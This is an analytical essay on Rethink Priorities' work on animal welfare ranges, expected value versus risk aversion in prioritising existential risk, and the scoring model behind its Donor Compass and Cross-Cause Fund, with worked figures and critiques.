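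Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's feelings are, so the researchers started from theories about what feelings are for, such as signaling what is good or bad, giving an animal a common scale for comparing options, or helping it learn. They then reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The traits included parental care, having a self-concept, and reversal learning, the ability to stop a rewarded behavior and switch to another.

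Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned this evidence into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species has each trait, from "likely no" to "likely yes", or marked it "unknown".
2. A computer program drew a probability from the matching band, such as 50 to 75% for "lean yes", and used it to decide at random whether the animal had the trait. Unknown traits counted as absent.
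3. The program added up the traits, giving five times the weight to those the team was confident about.
4. It applied a formula to the total and divided the result by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait.

The program did this 10,000 times for each of eight models, most of which differ in their formula or their list of traits. Suppose two traits have a weight of 5 and two have a weight of 1. A human has all four and scores 12, and in one run an animal has one of each and scores 6. A model that uses the plain totals gives the animal a welfare range of 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, while a model that cubes them gives 216 ÷ 1,728 = 0.125. Another formula divides traits related to feeling by traits related to thinking, which favors animals that feel a lot and reason little. The team gave all eight models equal weight.

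The team then made two adjustments. One was for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do. One clue is how fast a light must flash before it looks steady to them. The team put a 70% chance on such differences existing and mattering morally, and a 40% chance on the flashing-light measure tracking them, so it gave the measure 28% weight (0.7 × 0.4).

The researchers also multiplied each welfare range by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning it can feel anything at all. They started from estimates three colleagues had made in 2019. They raised the probability if the animal showed more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans do, and lowered it if it showed fewer. The median estimate rose from 82% to 90% for chickens and from 31% to 33% for salmon.

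### The estimates

Rethink Priorities published the results in January 2023. The table gives them as fractions of the human welfare range, along with Duffy's median probabilities of sentience:

| Animal | Probability of sentience | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 97% | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 90% | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 78% | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
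| Carp | 33% | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 42% | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 33% | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 31% (borrowed from crabs) | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 22% | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 4% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

Fischer's book keeps the basic method but gives higher figures for carp, shrimp and black soldier flies. The researchers call the 2023 numbers placeholders. Assuming hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, the researchers are 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other. They are 60% confident that the invertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges.

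A donor who wants to maximize expected value needs the mean rather than the median. The two are almost the same for chickens, but in Duffy's results the mean for shrimp is 0.19, more than six times the median of 0.029. The intervals are also easy to misread. A shrimp either feels something or feels nothing, and the median probability of sentience used for shrimp makes it more likely that they feel nothing. The published median is above zero only because the team multiplied the welfare range by the probability of sentience in every run.

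Rethink Priorities ranks bees above salmon, a result it finds implausible. It kept the result because the intervals for the two animals overlap heavily and it knew of no principled way to correct the scores. A reader found a likely cause in the technical document. The 2019 estimates did not cover salmon or carp, so the team used the crabs' probability of sentience as the starting point for both fish. If salmon were as likely to be sentient as chickens, their mean welfare range would nearly double, from 0.14 to about 0.26.

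### What a year outside a cage is worth

Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with a hen that is halfway to her worst possible state in a cage and a quarter of the way there in a cage-free barn. The move gains her a quarter of the negative half of her welfare range. If we assume that pleasure and pain extend equally far from neutral in both species, half of a hen's range compares with half of a human's in the same ratio as the whole ranges do. The gain is therefore 0.25 × her welfare range, in healthy human years per year outside the cage. (The first published version of this example came out at half the correct figure, because it compared half of the hen's range with all of the human one.)

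| Point in the interval | Welfare range | Healthy years gained per hen per year | Hen-years equal to one healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| Median | 0.332 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 95th percentile | 0.869 | 0.217 | 5 |

For the price of averting one death, a donor could spare 8,200 hens. If each hen gains one such year, their total gain is worth about 4 healthy years at the bottom of the interval, 680 at the median and 1,780 at the top. If averting the death saves 60 healthy years, nets are about 15 times as good as the campaign at the bottom of the interval, while the campaign is 11 times as good as nets at the median and 30 times as good at the top. The two are equally good at a welfare range of about 0.03.

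These results also depend on how badly off a caged hen is, which the project did not try to estimate, and on the assumption that the ranges are symmetrical around neutral. If nine-tenths of a hen's range lay below neutral, while the human range stayed symmetrical, every gain in the table would be 1.8 times as large.

### The dispute over neuron counts

The low end of the chicken interval comes almost entirely from one extra model, in which an animal's welfare range is proportional to its number of neurons. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so the model puts a chicken's welfare range at about 1/390 of a human's. A shrimp's would be about a millionth of a human's. The team gave this model a one-ninth weight alongside the other eight. Without it, the 5th percentile for chickens is 0.086 instead of 0.002, and the cage-free campaign beats nets across the whole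 interval.

Tomasik, the philosopher William MacAskill and the blogger Scott Alexander have all suggested neuron counts as a rough guide. Researchers can in principle count neurons, and the counts match many people's intuitions about which animals matter more. In Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, Adam Shriver accepts these advantages but finds little reason to think that more neurons mean more intense feelings.

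One argument for neuron counts is that they track intelligence, which makes an animal matter more. Shriver replies that children do worse on intelligence tests, yet we don't discount their pain. Intelligence may even soften suffering, since a person can take comfort in knowing that pain will soon end.

Studies of pain don't consistently show that a larger brain produces more experience. Some associate greater sensitivity with more volume in the relevant brain regions, and others find the opposite. Researchers have run hundreds of brain-imaging experiments on pain without finding a reliable way to measure its intensity from a scan, and Shriver says the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons.

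Animals need some minimum number of neurons for abilities related to welfare, but bees have few neurons and still recognize objects across senses and appear to play. Shriver concludes that it is better to test for such abilities directly and use neuron counts as one measure among many.

His arguments are a good reason not to rely on neuron counts alone, but they don't settle how much weight the counts should get. That weight matters less than whether one uses the mean or the median. Someone who is 90% confident in neuron counts and gives the other eight models the remaining 10% would still get a mean of about 0.021 for shrimp, 21,000 times the neuron-count figure, but a median close to a millionth.

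Coefficient Giving's point about the choice of unit applies here too. Duffy's mean for chickens is 0.33 when measured in human units. If we measure in hens instead, and treat the eight other models as a single estimate of 0.37, a person is worth 410 hens on the neuron-count model and 2.7 on the rest. The average with the team's weights is about 48 hens. A hen is then worth 0.02 of a person, just below the value at which nets and hens tie, so the nets now rank higher.

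### Do the traits track feeling?

An earlier report, Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, found that some kinds of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a wider range of intensity and others with a narrower one. A trait could therefore count in the wrong direction. The team shares some of these doubts, but it kept a broad list because it had no independent measure of welfare ranges to test the traits against. It also scored each trait as present or absent, even though a hen's parental care is different from a person's.

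*A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, a methods paper from the project, suggests that a panel of experts could weight the traits. That would make the weights depend less on a few researchers, but the experts would have no objective measure of intensity either.

Gaps in the evidence push the estimates in both directions. Reviewers rarely found evidence that an animal lacks a trait, which may make the scores too high. Counting unknown traits as absent makes them lower. Rethink Priorities thinks a discount of 25 to 50% might be reasonable, but not one of 90%. Halving the chicken estimate would still leave it more than five times as high as the value needed to tie with nets.

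The scoring rules out very low values in some models. A model that simply adds up 90 equally weighted traits would give an animal with only one of them a welfare range of 1/90, so it could never give a millionth to an animal with any of the traits, even if a millionth were correct. Duffy warns that the intervals reflect uncertainty within the method but not about the method as a whole, so a skeptic can reasonably use a wider interval.

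Nuño Sempere, a reader who had thought chickens mattered much less than the new estimates implied, proposed combining the estimates with his prior opinion. Fischer replied that people should basically ignore such opinions, which are probably biased and often reflect how much someone cares about chickens instead of what chickens feel. He is right to distinguish the two, but ignoring prior opinions altogether puts a lot of trust in a method that nobody can test against what it is meant to measure.

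### If welfare is more than pleasure and pain

Many people think freedom, achievement, love or life itself is good for a person beyond how it feels. If animals have fewer of these goods, hedonism overstates their share of welfare. Rethink Priorities argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, so rejecting hedonism might cut the animal estimates by about two-thirds. It estimates in *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* that the effect is probably less than a factor of ten.

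A reader who had always given to human causes thought that this understated the problem for anyone who puts a high value on life itself. Fischer answered that many calculations would still favor corporate campaigns even if other goods made the human range 100 times as large relative to animals'. In the example above, however, cutting the chicken median a hundredfold makes nets almost nine times as good as the campaign. A tenfold cut leaves them about equal, and a cut of two-thirds leaves the campaign almost four times as good as nets.

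Someone may also reject unitarianism and hold that a person's welfare counts for more than the same amount of welfare in a hen. Rethink Priorities considers this view very hard to defend but accepts that anyone who holds it should discount the estimates. Davis agrees that more options for low animal weights could be useful in the Donor Compass, the organization's tool for turning a donor's views into a budget.

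Hedonism also limits the method's use for AI systems. Fischer thinks their welfare ranges matter more than the usual question of whether they are sentient. But he considers estimating them basically intractable under hedonism for now, because there is no reason to think that any state of an AI system is of the same type as an animal's pleasure or pain.

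## Does maximizing expected value put existential risk ahead of every other cause?

The people alive today may be a tiny share of everyone who will ever live. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, another 100 trillion people will live. A $1 million gift that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, while the same amount spent on malaria nets would save 243. The gift would still save more lives in expectation than nets if the one-in-a-billion figure were 400 times too high.

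The argument relies on expected value maximization, the rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. In the CURVE sequence, a set of reports published in late 2023, Rethink Priorities questioned both the rule and the belief that it puts existential risk first. In the introduction, *Causes and uncertainty*, Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck acknowledge that philosophers have strong arguments for the rule, but they doubt that it leads so quickly to prioritizing existential risk.

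### How long will the danger last?

The calculation above assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for a million years. To do so, it would also have to survive every later danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model by Toby Ord to work out how much this matters.

Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 0.8, the chance of surviving two is 0.8 × 0.8, and so on. These chances add up to 4, so humanity can expect to survive for 4 centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 5 in total, this one and 4 more, so halving the risk adds 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 centuries.

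With a constant risk r per century, expected survival is (1 − r) ÷ r centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds exactly f centuries, whatever the value of r. Halving a higher risk raises the chance of surviving this century by more, but the expected future after that is shorter. Halving a 2% risk therefore adds 0.5 centuries, the same as halving a higher one.

The result changes if this is a "time of perils", when risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 1,000 centuries, including this one. Expected survival is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 centuries, which makes the same work 200 times as valuable as before.

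The danger also has to end soon. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a halving of this century's 20% risk and shows the gain in centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 0.5 |

People who think that extinction is likely this century therefore need to explain why it will soon become very unlikely. Thorstad finds their explanations weak. If new technology created the danger, more powerful technology could make it worse. Some hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they rarely say how that would cut the risk a hundredfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and engineered diseases come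 from technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, though many people who work on AI risk are counting on it.

In his model, the benefit of spending on safety may not be astronomical, but it could still exceed that of nets. A century with 8 billion people alive contains 800 billion years of life. If each death that nets avert saves 60 years, $1 million of nets saves about 14,600 years. Even at a constant 20% risk, $1 million spent on safety would match that if it cut this century's risk by about 1.8 parts in 100 million.

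In Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard splits the AI argument into 18 premises, including that safe AI can deal with all other existential risks, that it will stay safe indefinitely, that bad actors will never control it and that future lives will be good. If all 18 are necessary and independent, a credence of 90% in each gives 15% for the whole argument, 75% gives 0.56% and 50% gives 0.0004%. Bernard warns that this kind of multiplication can mislead and that some premises may be unnecessary. The premises are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that could prevent engineered pandemics could probably stop a rival AI too.

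The argument for putting existential risk first can still hold for a donor who maximizes expected value, even if the donor thinks risk is very unlikely to fall to a low level. If there is a 0.56% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after this century, that possibility alone adds 5.6 expected centuries to the value of halving today's risk, compared with 0.5 if risk never falls. But most of the value then comes from a scenario that the donor thinks is almost certainly false, and Bernard asks whether anyone should base donations on such small probabilities.

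### Three kinds of risk aversion

Letting small probabilities determine which option has the highest expected value has other odd consequences. If a stranger claimed magical powers and promised you a large enough reward for your wallet, you should hand it over, however unlikely the claim. Donors might also have to move aid from people to insects and shrimp, which are so numerous that even a small chance that they are sentient outweighs everything else. Fischer and Clatterbuck describe three kinds of risk aversion that a donor could adopt instead of maximizing expected value.

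Consider a project that has a 1% chance of preventing extinction and so raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81%. If survival is worth 1,000 units of good, the project is worth 10 units in expectation. The alternative is to do 10 units of good for certain. Someone who maximizes expected value is indifferent, but a risk-averse donor is not:

- **Avoiding the worst** means giving extra weight to the worst states of the world. In one version of a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, the donor squares the probability of the better outcome. The project raises that weight from 0.8² to 0.81², so it is worth about 16 units and beats the certain option.
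- **Difference-making risk aversion** means disliking the chance that one's own gift does nothing or does harm. If the donor squares the 1% chance of making a difference, the project is worth 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 units, a hundredth of the certain option.
- **Ambiguity aversion** means disliking probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Suppose the project's effect on survival could equally well be +3 or −1 percentage points. The average is still +1, but a donor who gives the lower figure three-quarters of the weight gets 0 and considers the project worthless.

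Duffy applied these attitudes to actual causes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). She compared risky and conservative existential risk projects with others, including cage-free campaigns and malaria nets. She credited "long-term" projects with 10,000 to 100,000 years of the future they save, and "near-term" ones with 100 to 1,000 years. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of good per $1,000, a score of 4 means 10,000, and a negative score means the donor should consider the project harmful. Scores are best compared within a column, because units can differ between columns.

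| Option | Expected value | Difference-making, moderate | Ambiguity aversion, higher | Avoiding the worst, moderate | Avoiding the worst plus higher ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, long-term, risky | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.1 | 4.3 | −4.2 |
| Existential risk, long-term, conservative | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Existential risk, near-term, conservative | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
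| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Difference-making risk aversion moves all three existential risk projects from above bed nets to far below them. The projects do better under the other two attitudes. Even with higher ambiguity aversion, the conservative long-term project is about 40 times as good as cage-free campaigns, and only the risky project becomes unacceptable. A donor who worries about uncertain probabilities therefore has reason to avoid some existential risk work but not all of it.

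The effect of avoiding the worst is less clear than Fischer and Clatterbuck suggest. They write that it should make work on existential risk even more attractive. In Duffy's results, such work stays ahead, but the conservative project's lead over cage-free campaigns shrinks from about 30 times to about 6 times.

Cage-free campaigns do well in every column and are always at least 40 times as good as nets. That lead depends on Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges and on how many hens each dollar helps. With The Humane League's later figure of two hens per dollar, the median welfare range and one year's benefit per hen, the score would be about 2.2 instead of 3.1, and the campaigns would still be about eight times as good as nets under expected value.

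Diminishing returns are one reason to split donations among several charities. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?*, Buchak argues that aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity can each be another.

### The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities released a tool that lets people make such comparisons with their own assumptions. Users enter a range for each input, such as the cost of a project, the share of a hen population that a campaign affects, or the yearly risk of extinction in each future era. The tool draws 150,000 random values for every input, calculates a result from each set, and reports all results in healthy human years per $1,000. It takes estimates for health charities from outside sources such as GiveWell and adds a margin of uncertainty. Its results for animals use the welfare ranges.

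Many models account for possible failure with a discount, reducing every result by 30% if a project has a 30% chance of failing. In each run, Rethink Priorities' program instead randomly selects whether the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. For an AI safety project, it also randomly selects whether a catastrophe happens. Most runs show no benefit, because no catastrophe was coming or the project failed to stop it. In a few runs the project saves humanity, and in others it causes an extinction that would not have happened otherwise. The average is the same as with a discount, but users can see how often their money would achieve nothing.

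By default, the program ignores everything after the year 3023 and assumes that people stay on Earth. If users extend the period, the program assumes that humanity spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction. Doubling the speed multiplies the occupied volume by eight. The speed of expansion and the time until extinction affected the value of existential risk work more than anything else.

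When the team allowed a long future, existential risk projects had the highest expected value, but 150,000 runs were too few to show it. The estimates swung between positive and negative from one attempt to the next. For example, suppose a project has a two in a million chance of preventing extinction and a one in a million chance of causing it. In 150,000 runs, there is a 64% chance that neither happens and about a 10% chance that the project looks harmful on balance. In a billion runs, it would prevent about 2,000 extinctions and cause about 1,000, so its benefit would be obvious, although a real donor gets only one run.

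The best animal projects had a much higher expected value than the leading health charities, with somewhat more uncertainty. Even for these ordinary projects, much of the expected value came from rare combinations of extreme inputs. The limits a user sets on an input's range can therefore matter more than the middle of that range.

The program draws each input independently, so it misses correlations that could reverse a result. If AI projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread through space quickly, their expected value might be very negative. The program also covers only extinction and smaller catastrophes, so it cannot represent other fates as bad as extinction, such as a permanent tyranny or the astronomical suffering that worried the Foundational Research Institute.

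### Fewer generations, or a different morality

Some people argue that existential risk should come first even without a vast future, because a catastrophe would kill billions of people now. Rethink Priorities tested this by counting only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. On that count, bed nets saved about 19 healthy years per $1,000, cage-free campaigns saved about 1,130, and existential risk projects saved between 13 and 844 under assumptions the researchers did not consider implausible. To be ten times as cost-effective as nets, a project had to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion.

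Fischer and Clatterbuck conclude that over this period existential risk work is competitive with animal work and probably no more than ten times as good as global health work. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a separate rough estimate on the EA Forum, also finds existential risk work about as cost-effective as near-term work if only people alive today count. A tenfold advantage over global health would still be an excellent reason to fund AI safety, but it would not justify ignoring every other cause.

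Another report used contractualism instead of expected value. Contractualism is the view that people should act in ways they can justify to everyone affected, and contractualists usually compare individual claims instead of adding them up. A child who may well die of malaria without a bednet has a much stronger claim to help than someone whose risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would fall by one in a million, however many others share that small benefit. The report therefore ranks the most reliable health programs above existential risk work, and probably above most animal work, even if those have higher expected value.

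The refusal to add up claims is open to objection. A flood barrier that removes a one in 10,000 risk of death for a million people would save 100 lives in expectation, but a contractualist who compares claims one at a time might prefer to cure a single patient. Fischer and Clatterbuck need only the weaker conclusion that a donor should not be certain that the option with the highest expected value is the best one. Most philosophers reject the view that consequences alone decide what is right, which gives donors a reason for doubt.

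### Are the inputs arbitrary?

Readers on the EA Forum, where Rethink Priorities introduced the model, criticized its default inputs. One thought that surviving the present danger could be worth 10^70 happy lives and that the model undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20. Another thought that the default AI "megaproject", which costs at least $8 billion, would surely have more than a 3% chance of success. The staff replied that money alone may not solve the technical problem, and that getting companies and governments to adopt a solution could be just as hard. They conceded that a higher chance of having some effect, good or bad, would be plausible.

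The staff had first planned to supply authoritative defaults but could not agree on them. They told users to put little trust in the ones they chose, but a reader pointed out that many people will use them anyway. In reply, the staff suggested offering several sets of inputs from people with different views, which would make the disagreement visible.

Better research may not settle the most important inputs. Suppose a donor gives equal probability to each tenfold step in the size of the future, from 10 lives to 10^70. Each step adds ten times as much expected value as the one before, so the arbitrary upper limit determines almost the whole result. If the probability instead falls tenfold with each step, every step adds the same amount and the upper limit hardly matters. No evidence available today can establish which pattern is right.

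The future's expected value might not exist. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* discusses the Pasadena game, a gamble whose positive and negative terms give different totals depending on the order of addition. If the future resembles that game, maximizing expected value gives no guidance, and Wilkinson finds an argument for risk aversion in such cases.

The sequence's researchers also tried to measure how fast forecasts lose their value, using trials in development economics with results over 1 to 20 years. Uncertainty grew with time, so they gave long-term estimates less weight. A contributor to the discussion of *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review, noted that whether the weight should fall depends on what else becomes more uncertain. A common rule gives a new estimate the weight P ÷ (P + E), where P is the variance of the forecaster's prior beliefs and E is the variance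 of the estimate's error. If both start at 1, the weight is a half. If E grows to 9 and P stays at 1, the weight falls to a tenth, but if both grow to 9, it stays at a half. Twenty years of data on poverty programs are also weak evidence about the next thousand years.

### Is risk aversion reasonable?

Economists usually explain risk aversion by the falling value of extra money, since a second million dollars improves a person's life less than the first. One of Duffy's readers objected that this does not apply to lives, because the thousandth person saved matters as much as the first. Theories like Buchak's avoid this objection because they change the weight given to probabilities, not the value of each life. But nobody knows how much to change the weights. Duffy set the moderate level of risk aversion partly by intuition and partly with a Twitter poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents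 would give up saving 10 people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 was above 5%. Someone who maximized expected value would accept any chance above 1%.

Risk-averse donors can also save fewer people as a group. In one of Duffy's examples, a donor can save 10 people with 99% certainty or take a 1% chance of saving 1,200. If 100,000 donors face separate choices like this, the cautious option saves about 990,000 people and the gamble saves about 1.2 million, with almost no chance of doing worse. If every donor chooses caution to avoid a likely personal failure, about 200,000 more people die. This is a good objection to risk aversion about many small, independent projects. It has less force for AI safety, where most projects succeed or fail together because they all depend on whether the same catastrophe happens.

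Another of Duffy's readers cited the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who defends long shots differently. If the total value of the world is already very uncertain, adding a small chance of an enormous gain can raise the probability of reaching every level of total value. Even someone who rejects expected value then has reason to take the gamble. Tarsney thinks this probably applies to existential risk but calls the case borderline, because other reasonable estimates lead to the opposite conclusion.

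Difference-making risk aversion attracts the most criticism. *Better difference-making views* argues that it tends to favor doing nothing. Any action may accidentally cause a tornado somewhere and prevent one elsewhere. The two effects cancel in expected value, but a donor who gives extra weight to causing harm will count the action as bad. Tomasik's chains of side effects suggest that almost every donation, including one for nets, has this problem. Nets score well in Duffy's model because it includes only direct effects.

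The attitude also seems self-regarding, because it concerns the donor's own record. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a flood will kill 100 people. A donor can pay for a diversion that saves them all if the flood comes but kills 99 other people if it doesn't. The diversion makes the world slightly better off, since a 50% chance of 100 deaths becomes a 50% chance of 99. A donor who is sufficiently averse to causing harm would still refuse to pay.

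Fischer and Clatterbuck reply that this kind of risk aversion is common and that philosophers have studied it too little. Duffy adds that many people join effective altruism because they want to be confident that they are doing good. Neither point shows that the attitude is right. A better defense is that many people think it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them, and someone who refuses to pay for the diversion may be thinking of the 99 people. But this defends only an aversion to doing harm, not to achieving nothing. This matters for Duffy's results because a project that can fail but cannot backfire would never get a negative score.

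## How does Rethink Priorities turn conflicting moral views into one budget?

A donor may find some truth in risk aversion, in expected value and in the case for animals, but has only one budget. In 2024 Rethink Priorities released two tools for such donors in a series called CRAFT. In the Portfolio Builder, the user enters a budget, an attitude to risk and assumptions about each type of project, and the tool suggests how to divide the money. The Moral Parliament treats moral theories as parties and gives more seats to those the user finds more credible. The user also describes what each project achieves, such as which kinds of beings it helps, and the tool works out an allocation.

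Users of both tools had to supply the opinions. In November of that year, Rethink Priorities (2024) acknowledged that it had so far avoided proposing credences of its own. It needed them for the Cross-Cause Fund, which opened on 20 May 2026 and divides donors' money among eight other funds:

- **Global health:** GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund
- **Animal welfare:** the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund, one for farm animals in general and one for cage-free campaigns
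- **Catastrophic risks:** Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity

Rethink Priorities compares funds because it lacks the staff to assess many individual projects, and the funds' managers already do that. It had objected to judging a project by the average of its cause, but judging a project by the average of its fund is a milder form of the same mistake. Rethink Priorities discloses that several of the funds belong to organizations that finance it.

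Anyone who disagrees with Rethink Priorities' opinions can run the same model in the Donor Compass, a free online quiz with four main questions. An advanced mode shows every input and lets the user choose how to combine worldviews.

### From simulations to a score

The model has four steps:

1. Simulate each fund's effects thousands or even millions of times, in units that suit its work, such as years of chicken suffering averted.
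2. Convert those results into one score for each fund under each worldview.
3. Hand out an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money.
4. Repeat the third step with several rules for combining worldviews, then average the resulting budgets.

The estimate for cage-free campaigns shows how much judgment the first step requires. Rethink Priorities combined two figures for how many hens The Humane League helped per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that the group helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar in 2025, which Rethink Priorities' staff turned into a distribution with a mean of 14. The Humane League's own figure was two. The staff multiplied this by 6 to 15, because it didn't account for how much sooner the campaigns had made change happen, and then cut the result by 70%, because the next dollar probably does less than past dollars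 did. This gave 3.6 to 9 hens per dollar. Weighting the two estimates equally gave about 10.

They did not apply the 70% cut to the other estimate, although it is also an average of past spending. The same cut would lower it from 14 to about 4, and the combined estimate to about 5. A reader who raised this point thought the newer estimate needed a smaller cut, so the answer probably lies between 5 and 10.

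For the second step, Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* uses data from 31 March 2026 and an imaginary donor who cares only about people, including those in the distant future. Each effect contributes:

**moral weight × the sum over all periods of (effect in the period × discount factor for the period)**

There are six periods, from the first five years to everything after 500 years. This donor's discount factors for them are 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third and 65 in the fourth. A year of life has a moral weight of 1, so these contribute 11,706 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.7, or about 12,892 (the walkthrough gives 12,895). Adding the benefits of less illness and higher incomes brings GiveWell's score to 20,024. According to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide)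 for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, the data show effects per $1 million, so each unit of the score costs about $50.

Sentinel Bio's score is 1.12 × 10^31, more than 10^26 times GiveWell's. Its simulated effects after 500 years are on the order of 10^32 years of life, because averting extinction saves every later generation. The donor multiplies the value of that period by a tenth, but this makes no practical difference, because GiveWell would come out ahead only if the factor were below about 2 in 10^28. A donor who enters zero may therefore get a completely different answer from one who enters any positive number a person is likely to choose.

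Staff confirmed this when a reader asked, but replied that the fund uses many worldviews, some of which give the distant future no weight. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than a century away. This limits the problem only if the rule for combining worldviews also limits how much influence one of them can have.

The third step accounts for diminishing returns. The walkthrough allocates money in $10 million increments, and the first goes to Sentinel Bio. This slightly lowers Sentinel Bio's score for the next $10 million, so the nuclear fund moves ahead with a score of 1.11 × 10^31. Of the first $100 million, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing because its score, 1.10 × 10^30, is a tenth of theirs. The default AI discount at launch, which cuts every other fund's score by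 40%, would still leave Sentinel Bio's score about six times the AI fund's.

### How a good bet becomes a harmful one

A worldview also includes a risk profile, which determines how the model condenses thousands of simulated outcomes into one number. The neutral profile takes the expected value. The "upside skeptical" profile counts outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, an outcome at percentile p gets the weight:

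**e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))**

The weight is about 22% at the 98th percentile, 1% at the 99th, and zero from the 99.9th upward. The model then divides the total by the average weight. Other profiles multiply harms by five, or make large benefits count for less and large harms for more.

A hypothetical project has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 0.5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and a 98.5% chance of doing nothing.

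| Risk profile | Treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Expected value (10 − 5) | 5 |
| Upside skeptical | Discounts the top 2.5% of outcomes | −5.1 |
| Downside critical | Multiplies harms by five (10 − 25) | −15 |
| Combined | Does both | −25.5 |

The upside skeptical profile removes almost all of the possible good, which lies in the top 1% of outcomes, and keeps all of the possible harm. The same thing happens to the real funds. For the walkthrough's imaginary donor, the scores are:

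| Fund | Neutral | Upside skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell scores highest under the skeptical profile because its simulated results vary little, so discounting the best of them hardly matters. The negative scores for catastrophic-risk work, such as −5 × 10^29, must come from simulations in which the work makes extinction more likely, and these can be rare. Rethink Priorities attributes the negative scores to the model treating the most likely outcome of this work as slightly harmful, but slight harm is far too small to produce a score of that size.

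The two columns also provide separate estimates of the gains and harms. If the skeptical profile removes nearly all of the gains, the AI fund's expected harms are about 2.7 × 10^31 and its expected gains about 2.8 × 10^31. Its gains are larger than Sentinel Bio's, at about 1.2 × 10^31, but exceed its harms by only 4%. Sentinel Bio's gains are more than 20 times its harms.

The AI fund's neutral score is therefore a small difference between two very large numbers. Increasing its estimated harms by 5% would make the fund look harmful even to a donor who simply maximizes expected value, while reducing them by 10% would more than triple its score. Nobody can estimate the harm done by AI safety grants to within 5%, so this comparison is very weak evidence about whether AI or biosecurity deserves more money.

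### Two rules for one disagreement

Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.8 in the skeptical profile and 0.2 in the neutral one, and otherwise holds the views above. The walkthrough divides $10 million using two aggregation methods, which are rules for combining several worldviews into one decision.

Credence-weighting gives each worldview a share of the money equal to its credence. That share goes to the fund that ranks first under the worldview, so the size of the scores does not matter. GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.

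The other method, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, takes a weighted average of each fund's scores across the worldviews and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. GiveWell's average is 0.2 × 20,024 + 0.8 × 19,796, or about 19,842. Sentinel Bio's is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 − 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29, or about 1.8 × 10^30, so Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

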